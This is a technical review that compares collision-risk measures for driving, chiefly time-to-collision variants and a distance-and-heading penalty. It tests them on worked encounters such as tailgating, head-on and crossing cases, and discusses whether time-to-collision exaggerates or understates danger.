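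The difference matters in ordinary oncoming traffic. The two cars on the country road are closing at 40 metres per second, with their centres 3.5 metres apart sideways. If both stay in their lanes, the two-dimensional TTC is infinite throughout, but the shortcut starts at 3 seconds, falls to 0.18 seconds just before the cars draw level, and then rises to infinity as they pass. Subtracting an allowance for the size of the cars makes the error worse. With an allowance of 4.5 metres, the shortcut reaches zero, the value for a collision, on every such pass.

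The two measures are easy to confuse because papers use the same name for both. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) describes its TTC as the time until two bounding boxes first overlap, but its printed formula is the shortcut, with an allowance for the boxes' size. If the symbols in its expression for closing speed stand for the cars' speeds and the difference between their headings, the closing speed is zero for two cars meeting head-on at equal speed, which would make TTC enormous. The software may well use a more sensible calculation than the printed formula.

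### Sideswipes and trailers

One-dimensional TTC cannot represent a car drifting into the side of another. Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani (2022), in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes*, added this case by splitting the motion into a part along the road and a part across it. They compute two times. The first is when the ego car's front will reach the other car's rear, and it counts only if the cars will overlap sideways at that moment. The second is when the ego car's side will reach the other car's side, and it counts only if the cars will overlap lengthways at that moment. The TTC is the smaller of the times that count, and the type of crash depends on which of the two it is.

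Suppose the ego car is travelling at 25 metres per second and moving sideways at 1 metre per second towards a lane where another car is travelling at 20. The cars' centre lines are 3.5 metres apart, and each car is 4.8 metres long and 1.6 metres wide, the size Guo and colleagues assume. If the other car's front is 20 metres ahead of the ego car's, the ego car will hit its rear in 3.0 seconds. If it is only 10 metres ahead, the ego car's front will draw level with its rear after 1.0 second, but their centre lines will still be 2.5 metres apart, so there will be no rear-end crash. Their sides will instead meet at 1.9 seconds. An implementation should use the absolute value of the remaining sideways offset. The printed condition omits this, so it counts a crash even when the ego car has already crossed the whole lane and come out on the far side.

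Guo and colleagues tested two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC) on recordings of 7,960 trips by 98 sedans in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in April 2013. They extracted 3,862 lane changes, calculated how often TTC fell below a threshold on each of 75 stretches of highway, and compared this with the crash rate there. The correlation was 0.51 for sideswipes and 0.36 for rear-end crashes. They tried many thresholds and reported the best, 5.0 seconds for sideswipes and 3.3 seconds for rear-end crashes, which inflates the correlations somewhat. They did not test one-dimensional TTC on the same roads, so it is unclear how much the second dimension improved the correlations.

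Their method assumes that both vehicles point the same way, which is reasonable for a gentle lane change on a highway but not for a roundabout or for a lorry whose trailer is at an angle to its tractor. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. It first rotates the other vehicle's dimensions and velocity into the ego vehicle's frame of reference. For a lorry, it then computes one TTC for the tractor and another for the trailer, using the tractor's motion to calculate the trailer's changing angle, and takes the smaller TTC. A second version assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed.

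They simulated 30 crashes in CARLA in which a lorry cut in on a car, half of them sideswipes. All the two-dimensional methods predicted the crashes. The new measures identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes as sideswipes, while the method of Guo and colleagues, adapted for trailers, identified 7. The new measures also predicted the time of impact more accurately. The table gives the average error in predictions made 1.38 seconds before impact, a typical driver's reaction time.

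| Crash type | Guo and colleagues, adapted | New, constant speed | New, constant acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe | 32.3% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Rear-end | 4.8% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

In one of the simulated sideswipes, one-dimensional TTC switched to infinity about 1.6 seconds before impact. In a separate roundabout test, it never predicted the crash. The new measures did well in both, but their earlier predictions were erratic. Two seconds before the sideswipes with the 13-metre trailer, the middle half of the constant-speed predictions spanned 3.1 seconds. Adding acceleration made little difference, perhaps because the manoeuvres were short. Because every simulated encounter ended in a crash, the experiment could not show how often the measures would raise a false alarm.

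### From seconds to a risk score

TTC is awkward to use as a danger signal because it runs backwards, with low values for high danger, and is often infinite. Designers usually convert it into a score between 0 and 1. Benabdelouahad and colleagues take the smallest TTC over all nearby vehicles and compute

$$R = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{3\ \text{s}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The score is 0 at three seconds or more, rises in a straight line as TTC falls, and reaches 1 at contact. Taking the smallest TTC means that only the most urgent vehicle counts, whereas the distance-and-heading penalty adds up all of them.

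The threshold, here three seconds, determines when the score starts to rise and how steeply. The same paper uses a threshold of 1.5 seconds for a term in its training reward. Mo and colleagues use five seconds and square the result, so the score rises slowly at first.

| TTC | Threshold 3 s | Threshold 1.5 s | Threshold 5 s, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 s | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
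| 2 s | 0.33 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 s | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 s | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 s | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contact | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When time-to-collision is below two seconds, the first and last scores are nearly the same, despite their different thresholds. The 1.5-second score is much lower until just before impact. None of these scores is a probability, so a score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance of a crash.

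There is no agreed TTC threshold. Westhofen's catalogue lists values from 1 to 3 seconds. According to Guo and colleagues, driver-assistance systems usually warn at 5 seconds, which leaves the driver time to react. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for closing speed. The braking needed to avoid hitting a car that holds its speed is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a car closing at 5 metres per second needs to brake at a mild 1.7 metres per second squared, but one closing at 25 metres per second needs 8.3, which is about the limit of its tyres. Davis and colleagues report that the Swedish researchers encountered this problem when they moved from city junctions to rural ones, and began to grade conflicts by TTC divided by closing speed.

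The catalogue lists two measures that summarize TTC over a whole drive. Time-exposed TTC is the total time TTC spends below the threshold. Time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far TTC falls below it. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds, and over one second TTC falls steadily from 1.5 seconds to 1 second and steadily recovers. Time-exposed TTC is then 1 second, and time-integrated TTC is 0.25 seconds squared.

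### Current use

Rules for emergency braking still use one-dimensional TTC. India's *AIS-185* (2026), a standard for automatic emergency braking systems, defines TTC as the distance to the target along the ego car's direction of travel, divided by the closing speed. It covers both car and pedestrian targets. For a pedestrian crossing the road, this TTC is the time until the car reaches the pedestrian's line of travel, whether or not the pedestrian will be in front of the car at that time.

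The two-dimensional version is more common in research software. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) computes it from the outlines of pedestrians and nearby vehicles, and feeds nine TTC values per time step into a model that predicts where the pedestrian will walk. Mo and colleagues use their ellipse version in a motion planner, which weighs the squared score against speed and comfort over the next ten seconds. They do not rely on it to prevent crashes, and a separate safety check can override the plan.

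TTC is also a standard way to score simulated driving. The US Federal Highway Administration's tool for finding conflicts in simulated traffic uses a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) adopted this threshold to study a system that warns drivers of hazards ahead. V-Max, a simulator that replays recorded traffic to train and test self-driving policies, includes TTC in its evaluation. Benabdelouahad and colleagues followed V-Max's evaluation protocol when they scored 50 real-world scenes ten times a second.

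## Both measures on the same encounters

Seven encounters between the same two cars show how the two measures differ. Each car is 5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and each lane is 3.5 metres wide. Liu and colleagues did not publish some of the settings the penalty needs. Here *d* is the distance between the cars' centres, and *d*₀ is 5 metres, so the distance factor equals 1 when the cars touch nose to nose. The length scale is one metre and the direction factor has a half-width of 30 degrees, unless stated otherwise. Penalty readings exclude the weight of −1.0, so a higher reading means more danger, and a reading above 1.0 would have ended an episode in the Liu system.

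A measure overstates danger if it gives a high reading when the cars will pass safely without anyone doing anything unusual. It understates danger if it gives a low reading when the cars are close to contact, or when one ordinary event, such as the car in front braking, would cause a crash.

### Side by side at 30 metres per second

Two cars are travelling abreast in neighbouring lanes at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Their centres are 3.5 metres apart and their sides are 1.7 metres apart. The distance factor is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, compared with 1 at the moment of contact in a head-on crash. The factor is so high because it in effect treats each car as a disc 5 metres across, and two such discs overlap whenever cars are abreast in adjacent lanes. With a length scale of ten metres, the factor falls to 1.16, which is still higher than at head-on contact.

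The direction factor removes this exaggeration. Each car is 90 degrees off the other's heading, far outside a 30-degree band, so the penalty is zero. With a half-width of 180 degrees, a quarter of the distance factor would remain. The penalty would be 1.12, and the episode would end because the ego car drove beside another car. TTC is infinite in every version because the cars are not getting closer.

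Models that estimate collision probability can also overstate the danger of cars passing in parallel. In *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*, Puphal, Probst and Eggert (2023) forecast each car's position as a bell-shaped probability distribution and estimate the chance of a collision from how much the distributions overlap. If the distributions are round, two cars passing close together get the same high risk whether their paths are parallel or at right angles. Stretching each distribution along the car's direction of travel makes the model rate parallel passing as safe. Unlike a narrow direction factor, this method still responds to the sideways gap. The overlap grows as the gap shrinks, so the estimated risk can rise if one car begins to drift toward the other.

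### The neighbour drifts in

Now the neighbouring car moves towards the ego car at 0.5 metres per second by turning only about one degree from its lane. If both cars keep the same velocity, the 1.7-metre gap closes in 3.4 seconds, which is the two-dimensional TTC. The cars stay abreast because their speeds along the lane are equal, so the one-dimensional TTC is infinite until their sides touch.

The penalty also stays at zero until contact. The distance factor rises from 4.5 to 24.5, but the formula multiplies it by the direction factor, which is zero. The direction factor prevented the false alarm in ordinary parallel driving, but here it also prevents any warning of the sideswipe.

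Widening the band only partly solves the problem. With a half-width of 120 degrees, the penalty rises from about 0.10 while the cars drive normally abreast to 0.56 when they touch, which gives a graded warning. But it also peaks at 0.66 when an oncoming car passes safely in the next lane, so any threshold low enough to detect this sideswipe would also flag ordinary two-way traffic.

The centre-distance shortcut also does badly here, but it overestimates the time to collision instead of underestimating it as usual. Dividing 3.5 metres by 0.5 metres per second gives 7 seconds, twice the true time. At the moment of contact, the centres are still 1.8 metres apart, so the shortcut gives 3.6 seconds.

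Even the two-dimensional TTC is accurate only if the neighbour's sideways speed stays constant. If that speed grows by 0.5 metres per second every second, the cars touch after 1.8 seconds instead of 3.4. Li and colleagues simulated a more extreme example, a merging car whose steering wheel stayed turned. They applied the one-lane formula across the road instead of along it and got 20.18 seconds when contact was 4.66 seconds away.

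*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) describes a similar case recorded in real traffic, a near-crash in which a car merged ahead of the ego car and forced it to brake. TTC never fell below 10.59 seconds, so any of the usual thresholds would have missed it. The braking rate needed to avoid a crash did give a warning.

### Head-on in one lane

Two cars are approaching each other in the same lane, each at 15 metres per second, with 60 metres between their front bumpers. Their closing speed is 30 metres per second, so both versions of TTC give 2 seconds. If each car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, they need a total of about 28 metres to stop. The drivers therefore have roughly one second to react.

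The penalty was designed for this encounter, and the direction factor is at its maximum of 1. But the centres are 65 metres apart, so the distance factor is $e^{-60}$, or about $10^{-26}$. The penalty reaches 0.05 only when the bumpers are 3 metres apart, 0.1 seconds before impact. The Liu system interacted with its simulator twice a second, and these cars get 15 metres closer in half a second. If the software calculated the penalty only at those steps, it would have about a one-in-five chance of recording a value above 0.05 before the crash.

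The penalty also leaves out speed, so the warning is longest when the crash would be mildest. The penalty always reaches 0.05 at the same 3 metres, so the warning time is 3 metres divided by the closing speed. Two cars approaching each other in a car park at 1 metre per second each would get 1.5 seconds of warning, while two cars at 30 metres per second each would get 0.05 seconds.

With a ten-metre length scale, the penalty reaches 0.05 at 30 metres, one second before impact. The two cars could then narrowly avoid each other if both braked hard immediately. The penalty rises this late because the length scale is short, and the timing varies with speed because the penalty depends only on distance.

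### The same cars in opposite lanes

If one of the cars moves over to its own lane, the encounter becomes ordinary two-way traffic. The cars' centres are now 3.5 metres apart sideways, and the cars will pass with 1.7 metres between their sides. The shortcut still gives 2.17 seconds, the same to two decimal places as for the head-on crash, so it exaggerates the danger here as it does on the country road.

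The two-dimensional TTC is infinite, which is right if both drivers stay in their lanes. But it doesn't show how small a change would put the cars on a collision course. If the oncoming car drifted towards the ego car at 0.73 metres per second or slightly more, TTC would drop from infinity to 2.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a heading change of less than three degrees would cause that drift.

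The penalty's reaction depends almost entirely on the width of the band:

- With a half-width of 30 degrees, it peaks at 0.0004, because the oncoming car leaves the band before it gets close.
- With a half-width of 90 degrees, it peaks at 0.27 about a tenth of a second before the cars draw level, nearly three times the routine step cost.
- With a half-width of 180 degrees, it peaks at 1.6. It stays above 1.0 for about a tenth of a second, so a system that checked it twice a second would end the episode on roughly one safe pass in five.

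The ten-metre length scale that gave an earlier warning of the head-on crash would raise the narrow band's peak to 0.13.

### Closing in from behind

The ego car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second in the same lane. TTC is 2 seconds, as in the head-on encounter. The ego car can avoid the crash by braking at 5 metres per second squared if it starts now. After a one-second delay, it would need to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than its tyres can deliver.

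The penalty stays at zero all the way to contact, whatever the half-width, because the car in front faces directly away from the ego car. The direction factor alone causes this, since the distance factor would reach 1 at contact. This is the most serious omission among the seven encounters, because the crash is certain if nobody acts, the closing speed is high, and the ego car only needs to brake to avoid it.

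Taken literally, Liu and colleagues' printed formula would reach 0.05 about 0.15 seconds before this crash but stay at zero for the head-on crash. Neither reading of the formula signals danger in both crashes.

Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on highways*, examined another measure based on distance and heading, called the driving safety field. It avoids this problem by putting heading and speed together inside the exponent. When one car is directly behind another, the force on the follower is proportional to

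$$r^{-a}\, e^{\,b\,(v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}})}$$

where *r* is the distance between the cars and *a* and *b* are positive constants. A leader that faces away lowers the result but does not set it to zero, and a faster approach raises it. The field does less well with cars driving abreast. The cosines in the exponent are then zero, which leaves a force that depends on distance but not on relative speed, so the field treats a neighbour much as the distance factor does.

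TTC can also mislead in this encounter if the ego car is accelerating. When Li and colleagues simulated an accelerating follower, one-dimensional TTC was initially 17.38 seconds, although the crash was 6.22 seconds away.

Small differences in the formula also matter. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) defines TTC as the distance divided by the absolute value of its rate of change. If the two cars swapped speeds, the gap would grow by 20 metres per second, but this version would still give 2 seconds. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) prints a formula that divides distance by the absolute difference between the cars' speeds. For the head-on crash, that difference is zero, so the formula gives no finite time. The error probably didn't affect the paper's results, because its TTC values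 came from a traffic simulator's built-in module.

### Tailgating

Two cars are travelling in the same lane at 30 metres per second, 6 metres apart. Most drivers would call this dangerous, but TTC is infinite because the closing speed is zero, and the penalty is zero because the car in front faces away.

If the car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the ego car does not react, the gap shrinks by 3t² metres in t seconds, so the cars touch after 1.4 seconds with a closing speed of 8.5 metres per second. TTC starts to fall when the braking begins, but it takes 0.56 seconds to drop below 1.5 seconds, which leaves 0.85 seconds before contact. Modified TTC, which includes acceleration, is also infinite until the system has measured the braking, and then it drops immediately to 1.4 seconds.

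A measure can detect the danger before anyone brakes only if it accounts for what would happen if someone did. Guo and colleagues mention one such measure, TTC with disturbance, which calculates the time to contact after a hypothetical disturbance to the leading vehicle. With a disturbance of 6 metres per second squared, it would be 1.4 seconds throughout the tailgating.

Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues include another, the potential indicator of collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD). It is the gap that would remain if both cars braked as hard as they could until they stopped, with the ego car starting late:

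$$\text{PICUD} = \text{gap} + \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2 - v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2a} - v_{\text{ego}}\, t_h$$

Here *a* is the braking rate and *t*ₕ is the driver's reaction time, set to one second. When the speeds are equal, the middle term is zero, so PICUD is 6 − 30 = −24 metres. A negative value means a crash. If both cars brake at the same rate, the ego car would have to react within 0.2 seconds to avoid one.

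That 0.2 seconds is also the time headway, the gap divided by the ego car's speed. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette* reports an average headway of 1.42 seconds in recorded highway driving, or about 43 metres at this speed. The extreme headway, based on the closest 2.5% of each driver's following, was 0.44 seconds, or 13 metres, which gives a PICUD of about −17. Human drivers therefore sometimes follow at distances that PICUD rates as a crash, but they usually avoid a collision because the car ahead rarely brakes that hard.

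PICUD can also miss a crash, because it compares only the places where the cars stop. *A Note on the Security of ITS* (2023) shows that two cars can collide before they stop even if the follower's calculated stopping point lies behind the leader's. Its example uses a five-second reaction time and braking at 20 metres per second squared, which it describes as extreme, but the same thing can happen with more ordinary values. Suppose the tailgating ego car reacts after 0.8 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the leader brakes at 6. The calculated stopping points leave a gap of 0.75 metres, but the cars touch 1.9 seconds after the leader starts to brake.

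*A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) finds that the inverse of TTC is very small in steady car-following, and addresses this same weakness by adding a term for potential risk to one for obvious risk. Distance alone would also detect the tailgater, but it cannot distinguish a 6-metre gap at 30 metres per second from a 6-metre gap in a slow queue. For this reason, the *Headway (HW)* entry in Westhofen's catalogue rates the reliability of following distance as low.

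### Crossing at right angles

Two cars approach a junction at right angles, each travelling at 15 metres per second with its centre 30 metres from the point where their paths cross. As in the earlier crossing example, the two-dimensional TTC is about 1.8 seconds and the shortcut gives 2.0 seconds. Salah and colleagues describe one-dimensional TTC as undefined or biased in crossing conflicts.

The penalty is zero up to contact because each car stays 45 degrees off the other's heading throughout the approach, well outside the 30-degree band. A constant angle with a shrinking distance is the classic sign of a collision course, but the direction factor depends only on the size of the angle. With a half-width of 90 degrees, the penalty at contact would be 0.30. Even with 180 degrees, the widest possible, it would be 0.88, still below the level that ended an episode.

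The two-dimensional TTC has a different weakness. If the other car starts 7.5 metres farther back, the ego car clears the patch of road where the paths cross 0.05 seconds before the other car enters it, yet TTC is infinite, the same as on an empty road. Westhofen and colleagues point out that TTC requires the motion model to put both road users in the same place at the same time, which can be "highly improbable" depending on how the model represents them.

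Post-encroachment time, the time between one car's exit from the patch and the other's arrival, describes this near miss much better. A system can predict it from current positions and speeds, as Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues did for lane changes. Here the prediction would be 0.05 seconds. Salah and colleagues report that analysts consider thresholds of up to 6 seconds, so this encounter would easily count as a conflict.

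TTC at junctions depends heavily on how software represents the cars. *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (2022) used a neural network to forecast vehicles' paths in an hour of recorded traffic at one intersection. It found 126 conflicts with a TTC of 2 seconds or less when the forecasts used the vehicles' outlines, but only 11 when they used centre points. With a threshold of 3 seconds, the figures were 240 and 102. In most crashes the vehicles' bodies touch but their centres never meet, so a TTC based on centre points misses these crashes.

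The same study measured how far vehicles strayed from a forecast that assumed constant speed and heading. The average error was about 1.5 metres after 2 seconds and 3.2 metres after 3 seconds. In the near miss above, the other car would have hit the ego car if it had started 0.7 metres farther forward. An infinite TTC two seconds before such an encounter is therefore weak evidence that the cars will miss each other.

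### The readings compared

The table gives each measure's reading at the start of the encounter, and for the penalty also how it develops.

| Encounter | Distance-and-heading penalty | One-dimensional TTC | Two-dimensional TTC | Centre-distance shortcut | Exaggerations and omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | The distance factor alone exaggerates (4.5) because it ignores direction |
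| Neighbour drifts in | 0 up to contact | Infinite | 3.4 s | 7.0 s | The direction factor hides the sideswipe; one-dimensional TTC ignores sideways motion; the shortcut ignores the cars' widths |
| Head-on, one lane | Practically 0; 0.05 at 0.1 s before impact | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | The penalty omits the danger until too late because of its short length scale and lack of speed |
| Head-on, opposite lanes | Peaks at 0.0004 | No shared lane | Infinite | 2.2 s | The shortcut exaggerates because it does not check whether the paths meet; a wide band makes the penalty exaggerate too |
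| Closing in from behind | 0 up to contact | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.3 s | The direction factor hides the crash because the leader faces away |
| Tailgating | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | All omit the danger: TTC and the shortcut because the closing speed is zero, the penalty because of the direction factor |
| Crossing at right angles | 0 up to contact | No shared lane | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | The narrow band hides the crash; two-dimensional TTC omits near misses because it requires overlap |

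## Does time-to-collision exaggerate danger?

Liu and colleagues reject TTC in one short paragraph. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. TTC is roughly inversely proportional to the distance between the cars.
2. An inverse falls off more slowly with distance than their exponential penalty, so it gives high readings while the other car is still far away.
3. A high reading long before contact exaggerates the danger.
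4. A penalty that rises only just before a crash loses nothing, because the car can learn to predict it.

The two middle steps are a reconstruction, because the paper goes straight from the proportion to the conclusion that TTC tends to exaggerate danger. It gives no data for any of the four steps.

### TTC and its inverse

At a fixed closing speed, time-to-collision (TTC) is proportional to distance, so the claim that it is inversely proportional is backwards. Its inverse, 1/TTC, is the closing speed divided by the gap, and this is inversely proportional to distance. For two cars closing at 10 metres per second, 1/TTC is 0.25 per second at 40 metres and 0.5 per second at 20 metres.

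Liu and colleagues presumably meant 1/TTC, which other researchers use to measure risk. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* uses it because TTC can become very large when there is little risk. The paper bases its alarm levels on the values of 1/TTC at which drivers began to brake in 75 dangerous car-following cases. In *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, Eggert and Puphal (2023) raise 1/TTC to a power and add a small constant, so that the score reaches 1 at contact instead of infinity.

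Even 1/TTC is inversely proportional to distance only if the closing speed is constant. With a 20-metre gap, 1/TTC is 0.05 per second for cars closing at 1 metre per second and 1.5 per second for cars closing at 30 metres per second, while the distance factor is the same in both cases.

### Inverse and exponential decay

The claim about decay is true for the published formula if distances are in metres. Increasing the distance from 10 metres to 20 halves 1/TTC but multiplies the distance factor by about 0.00005. The table shows how each quantity falls from its value at 5 metres, at a fixed closing speed.

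| Distance | 1/TTC | Distance factor, length scale 1 m | Distance factor, length scale 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 m | 0.50 | 0.0067 | 0.61 |
| 20 m | 0.25 | 0.0000003 | 0.22 |
| 40 m | 0.13 | practically zero | 0.030 |
| 80 m | 0.06 | practically zero | 0.0006 |

With a ten-metre length scale, the exponential and the inverse are close out to 20 metres. In general, the exponential falls proportionally faster than the inverse only at distances greater than its length scale. Most of the contrast Liu and colleagues draw therefore comes from the short scale. Many TTC scores in use also lack the inverse's long tail. For example, a score that starts at a threshold of three seconds is zero for any longer TTC.

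A steeper curve isn't necessarily more accurate. To call one of them an exaggeration, we need some idea of how fast danger really falls with distance. Eggert and Puphal offer one. They point out that TTC treats the predicted collision as certain, although many things can happen first to prevent it, such as a driver braking. They call these escape events and give them an average rate. If one comes every τ seconds on average, the chance that none comes before contact is

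$$P = e^{-\text{TTC}/\tau} = e^{-\text{gap}/(\tau \, \times \, \text{closing speed})}$$

This partly supports Liu and colleagues. If τ is two seconds, the chance of a crash is 37% at a TTC of 2 seconds and 0.7% at 10 seconds. That chance falls by a factor of about 55, while 1/TTC falls only by a factor of 5, so 1/TTC gives too much weight to distant hazards compared with this model.

In the model, danger also falls exponentially with distance, as in the Liu penalty, but the length scale is τ times the closing speed, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. A one-metre scale would be right at that speed only if an escape came every 0.05 seconds, and no driver reacts that fast. So the exponential shape is defensible, but a short scale that ignores speed understates the danger of fast approaches by far more than 1/TTC overstates it.

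Eggert and Puphal tested their escape model on 14 crashes reconstructed from German accident records, seven in car-following and seven at junctions. They altered each crash to produce a near-crash and a harmless encounter, and counted a score above 0.7 as an alarm. The escape model raised an alarm in 3 of the 14 near-crashes and none of the harmless encounters, while a score based on the time to closest encounter raised one in 11 near-crashes and 2 harmless encounters. The escape model also detected the real crashes earlier, on average 1.5 seconds ahead in car-following and 1.1 seconds at junctions, compared with about half a second for the closest-encounter score. The closest-encounter score decays more slowly, so it raised more false alarms without giving earlier warning.

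The sample is small, and Eggert and Puphal designed the best-performing measure and chose the settings for every measure tested. The result is also weak evidence about TTC itself. In the altered car-following scenes, the cars passed 7 metres apart, so a two-dimensional TTC computed from their actual paths would have been infinite.

### Whether an early reading is an exaggeration

Most early danger readings are exaggerated if they are treated as crash forecasts, because drivers usually take evasive action. The Federal Highway Administration's 2008 technical summary, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, defines a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless someone takes such action. It reports that simulations of 83 real junctions produced about 20,000 conflicts for each crash recorded there in insurance data. The ratio is rough because it compares simulated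 drivers' conflicts with real drivers' crashes.

Recordings of real driving support the same conclusion. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) counted hard braking in cars connected to Google's Android Auto. On controlled-access highways in California and Virginia, drivers braked hard about once every 330 miles. Police recorded 5.1 crashes per million vehicle-miles on such roads in California and 2.1 in Virginia. There were therefore roughly 600 hard-braking events per crash in California and 1,400 in Virginia, though drivers don't always brake hard to avoid a collision.

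But an alarm can be right even if the driver avoids the crash. In both Virginia and California, stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and number of lanes. If their model uses natural logarithms, a tenfold rise in hard braking was associated with a crash rate about 70% higher in Virginia but only about 5% higher in California.

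Whether the early reading is an error therefore depends on how it is used. It is far too high as an estimate of crash frequency, but a warning system needs it because a driver can evade only if there is time left. With a one-metre scale, the Liu penalty stays near zero until a tenth of a second before a head-on crash, which is too late to help either driver.

Liu and colleagues call their late-rising penalty "more conservative" than TTC, but safety engineers usually use the word in the opposite sense. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British guide from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, uses "conservative" for an estimate that errs on the safe side, such as an assessed radiation dose of 60 millisieverts where the best estimate is 15. It calls an estimate that errs on the unsafe side an "optimism". By this usage, the early TTC reading is conservative and the Liu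 penalty is optimistic. *Risk Words You Can't Use* (2005), a column for workplace-health professionals in *The Synergist*, warns that laypeople take a conservative estimate to mean a low one, which fits Liu and colleagues' usage.

Because their penalty was a training reward rather than a warning, its late rise may not harm the car's driving if the value function predicts the danger earlier. Their experiments did not test whether it does, which depends on how the value function is trained and how heavily it discounts future rewards. This question is also separate from whether TTC exaggerates danger.

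### The opposite charge

Other researchers complain that TTC understates danger. *HERMES* says it can err in both directions, giving false alarms when evasive action is already under way and missing hazards that do not yet show in the cars' current motion. Both errors occur because TTC assumes constant velocities. *HERMES* also cites a 2024 study in which TTC performed worse when predicting more than about two seconds ahead.

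Time-to-collision (TTC) can exaggerate danger in an ordinary stop. Suppose the ego car brakes at a gentle 2 metres per second squared and comes to rest 2 metres behind a stationary queue. Its TTC drops below 1.5 seconds when the gap is 6 metres and stays there for one second, with a minimum of 1.4 seconds. The stop is safe, but TTC is low because the calculation ignores the braking. Modified TTC, which includes the braking, is infinite throughout.

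TTC's misses are more serious. TTC is infinite whenever the ego car is no faster than the car ahead, as in the tailgating example. Time headway, the gap divided by the ego car's speed, is still finite in that case. Puphal and colleagues explain that it corresponds to the front car stopping instantly. When both cars are driving forward, the ego car's speed is greater than the closing speed, so headway is shorter than TTC, which makes TTC the less alarming of the two standard time measures for car-following.

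Worst-case TTC exaggerates danger because it allows for every possible acceleration. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) supplements TTC with a test based on all the positions each car could reach. In one example, the resulting collision time stayed near one or two seconds throughout, and a measure of evasive effort derived from it stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped.

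### If the car in front brakes now

Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, tried to measure how much danger TTC leaves out. The data were drone-style aerial recordings of an expressway merging zone in Nanjing, with 745,540 frames in which one vehicle followed another. In 51.2% of those frames, the follower was no faster than its leader, so TTC was infinite.

For each frame, Laughter calculated what would happen if the leader braked at that moment. The follower keeps its present acceleration during a reaction time and then brakes too. If the follower is already slowing down, the method ignores that deceleration and sets its acceleration to zero. The result is the smallest gap between the two vehicles, and a gap of zero or less counts as a counterfactual collision.

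In the central version, both vehicles brake at 6 m/s² and the follower reacts after one second. Among frames with a TTC above 1.5 seconds, 14.3% led to a counterfactual collision. The share was 14.4% with a threshold of 1.25 seconds and 13.6% with one of 4 seconds, so a much higher threshold hardly reduces it.

Infinite TTC explains only part of this. A counterfactual collision followed in 7.6% of the frames in which the follower was no faster than its leader, and these collisions make up roughly a quarter of all counterfactual collisions. In most of the others, the follower was closing so slowly that TTC was long.

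The follower's acceleration, which is new in this study, also matters less than the study's title suggests. In the three worst lanes, 19% to 23% of frames led to a counterfactual collision, but only 3.4% to 5.1% did so because of the acceleration. In the rest, the follower was too close to the vehicle ahead, which older measures such as PICUD can detect without using acceleration.

Laughter repeated the calculation with 27 combinations of assumptions. The share of "TTC-safe" frames with a counterfactual collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%, with a median near 15%. The table compares the two extremes with the central version. The gap column, calculated separately, shows how much room a follower needs if both vehicles are travelling steadily at 12 metres per second, about the median speed in the data.

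| Assumptions | Leader brakes at | Follower reacts after | Follower brakes at | Gap needed at 12 m/s | TTC-safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 1 m | 0.3% |
| Central | 6 m/s² | 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 12 m | about 14% |
| Harshest | 8 m/s² | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 27 m | 66.4% |

The spread is too wide for the study to establish how much danger TTC misses. The 15% is the middle of a chosen grid, not an estimate for real traffic. The harshest case combines a slow reaction with a leader that brakes twice as hard as its follower, and the nuclear guide warns that combining cautious assumptions in this way produces unrealistic results. Reaction time had the largest effect: averaged over the other settings, the share rose from 6.1% with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds to 38.7% with 1.5 seconds. The same gap could therefore be acceptable for a quick automated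 system but dangerous for a distracted driver.

Even so, the share was above zero in every combination. A simulation gave further support. With the leader braking at 6 metres per second squared and gaps of 12 to 20 metres, the collision rate rose from 22% to 60% as the follower's initial acceleration increased. Overall, the measure predicted contact in 16.5% of the simulated braking events, but contact occurred in 30.2%, because the simulated followers braked more gently than the formula assumed. Real drivers may behave differently from both the formula and the simulation, and the Nanjing recordings contain no crashes to check against.

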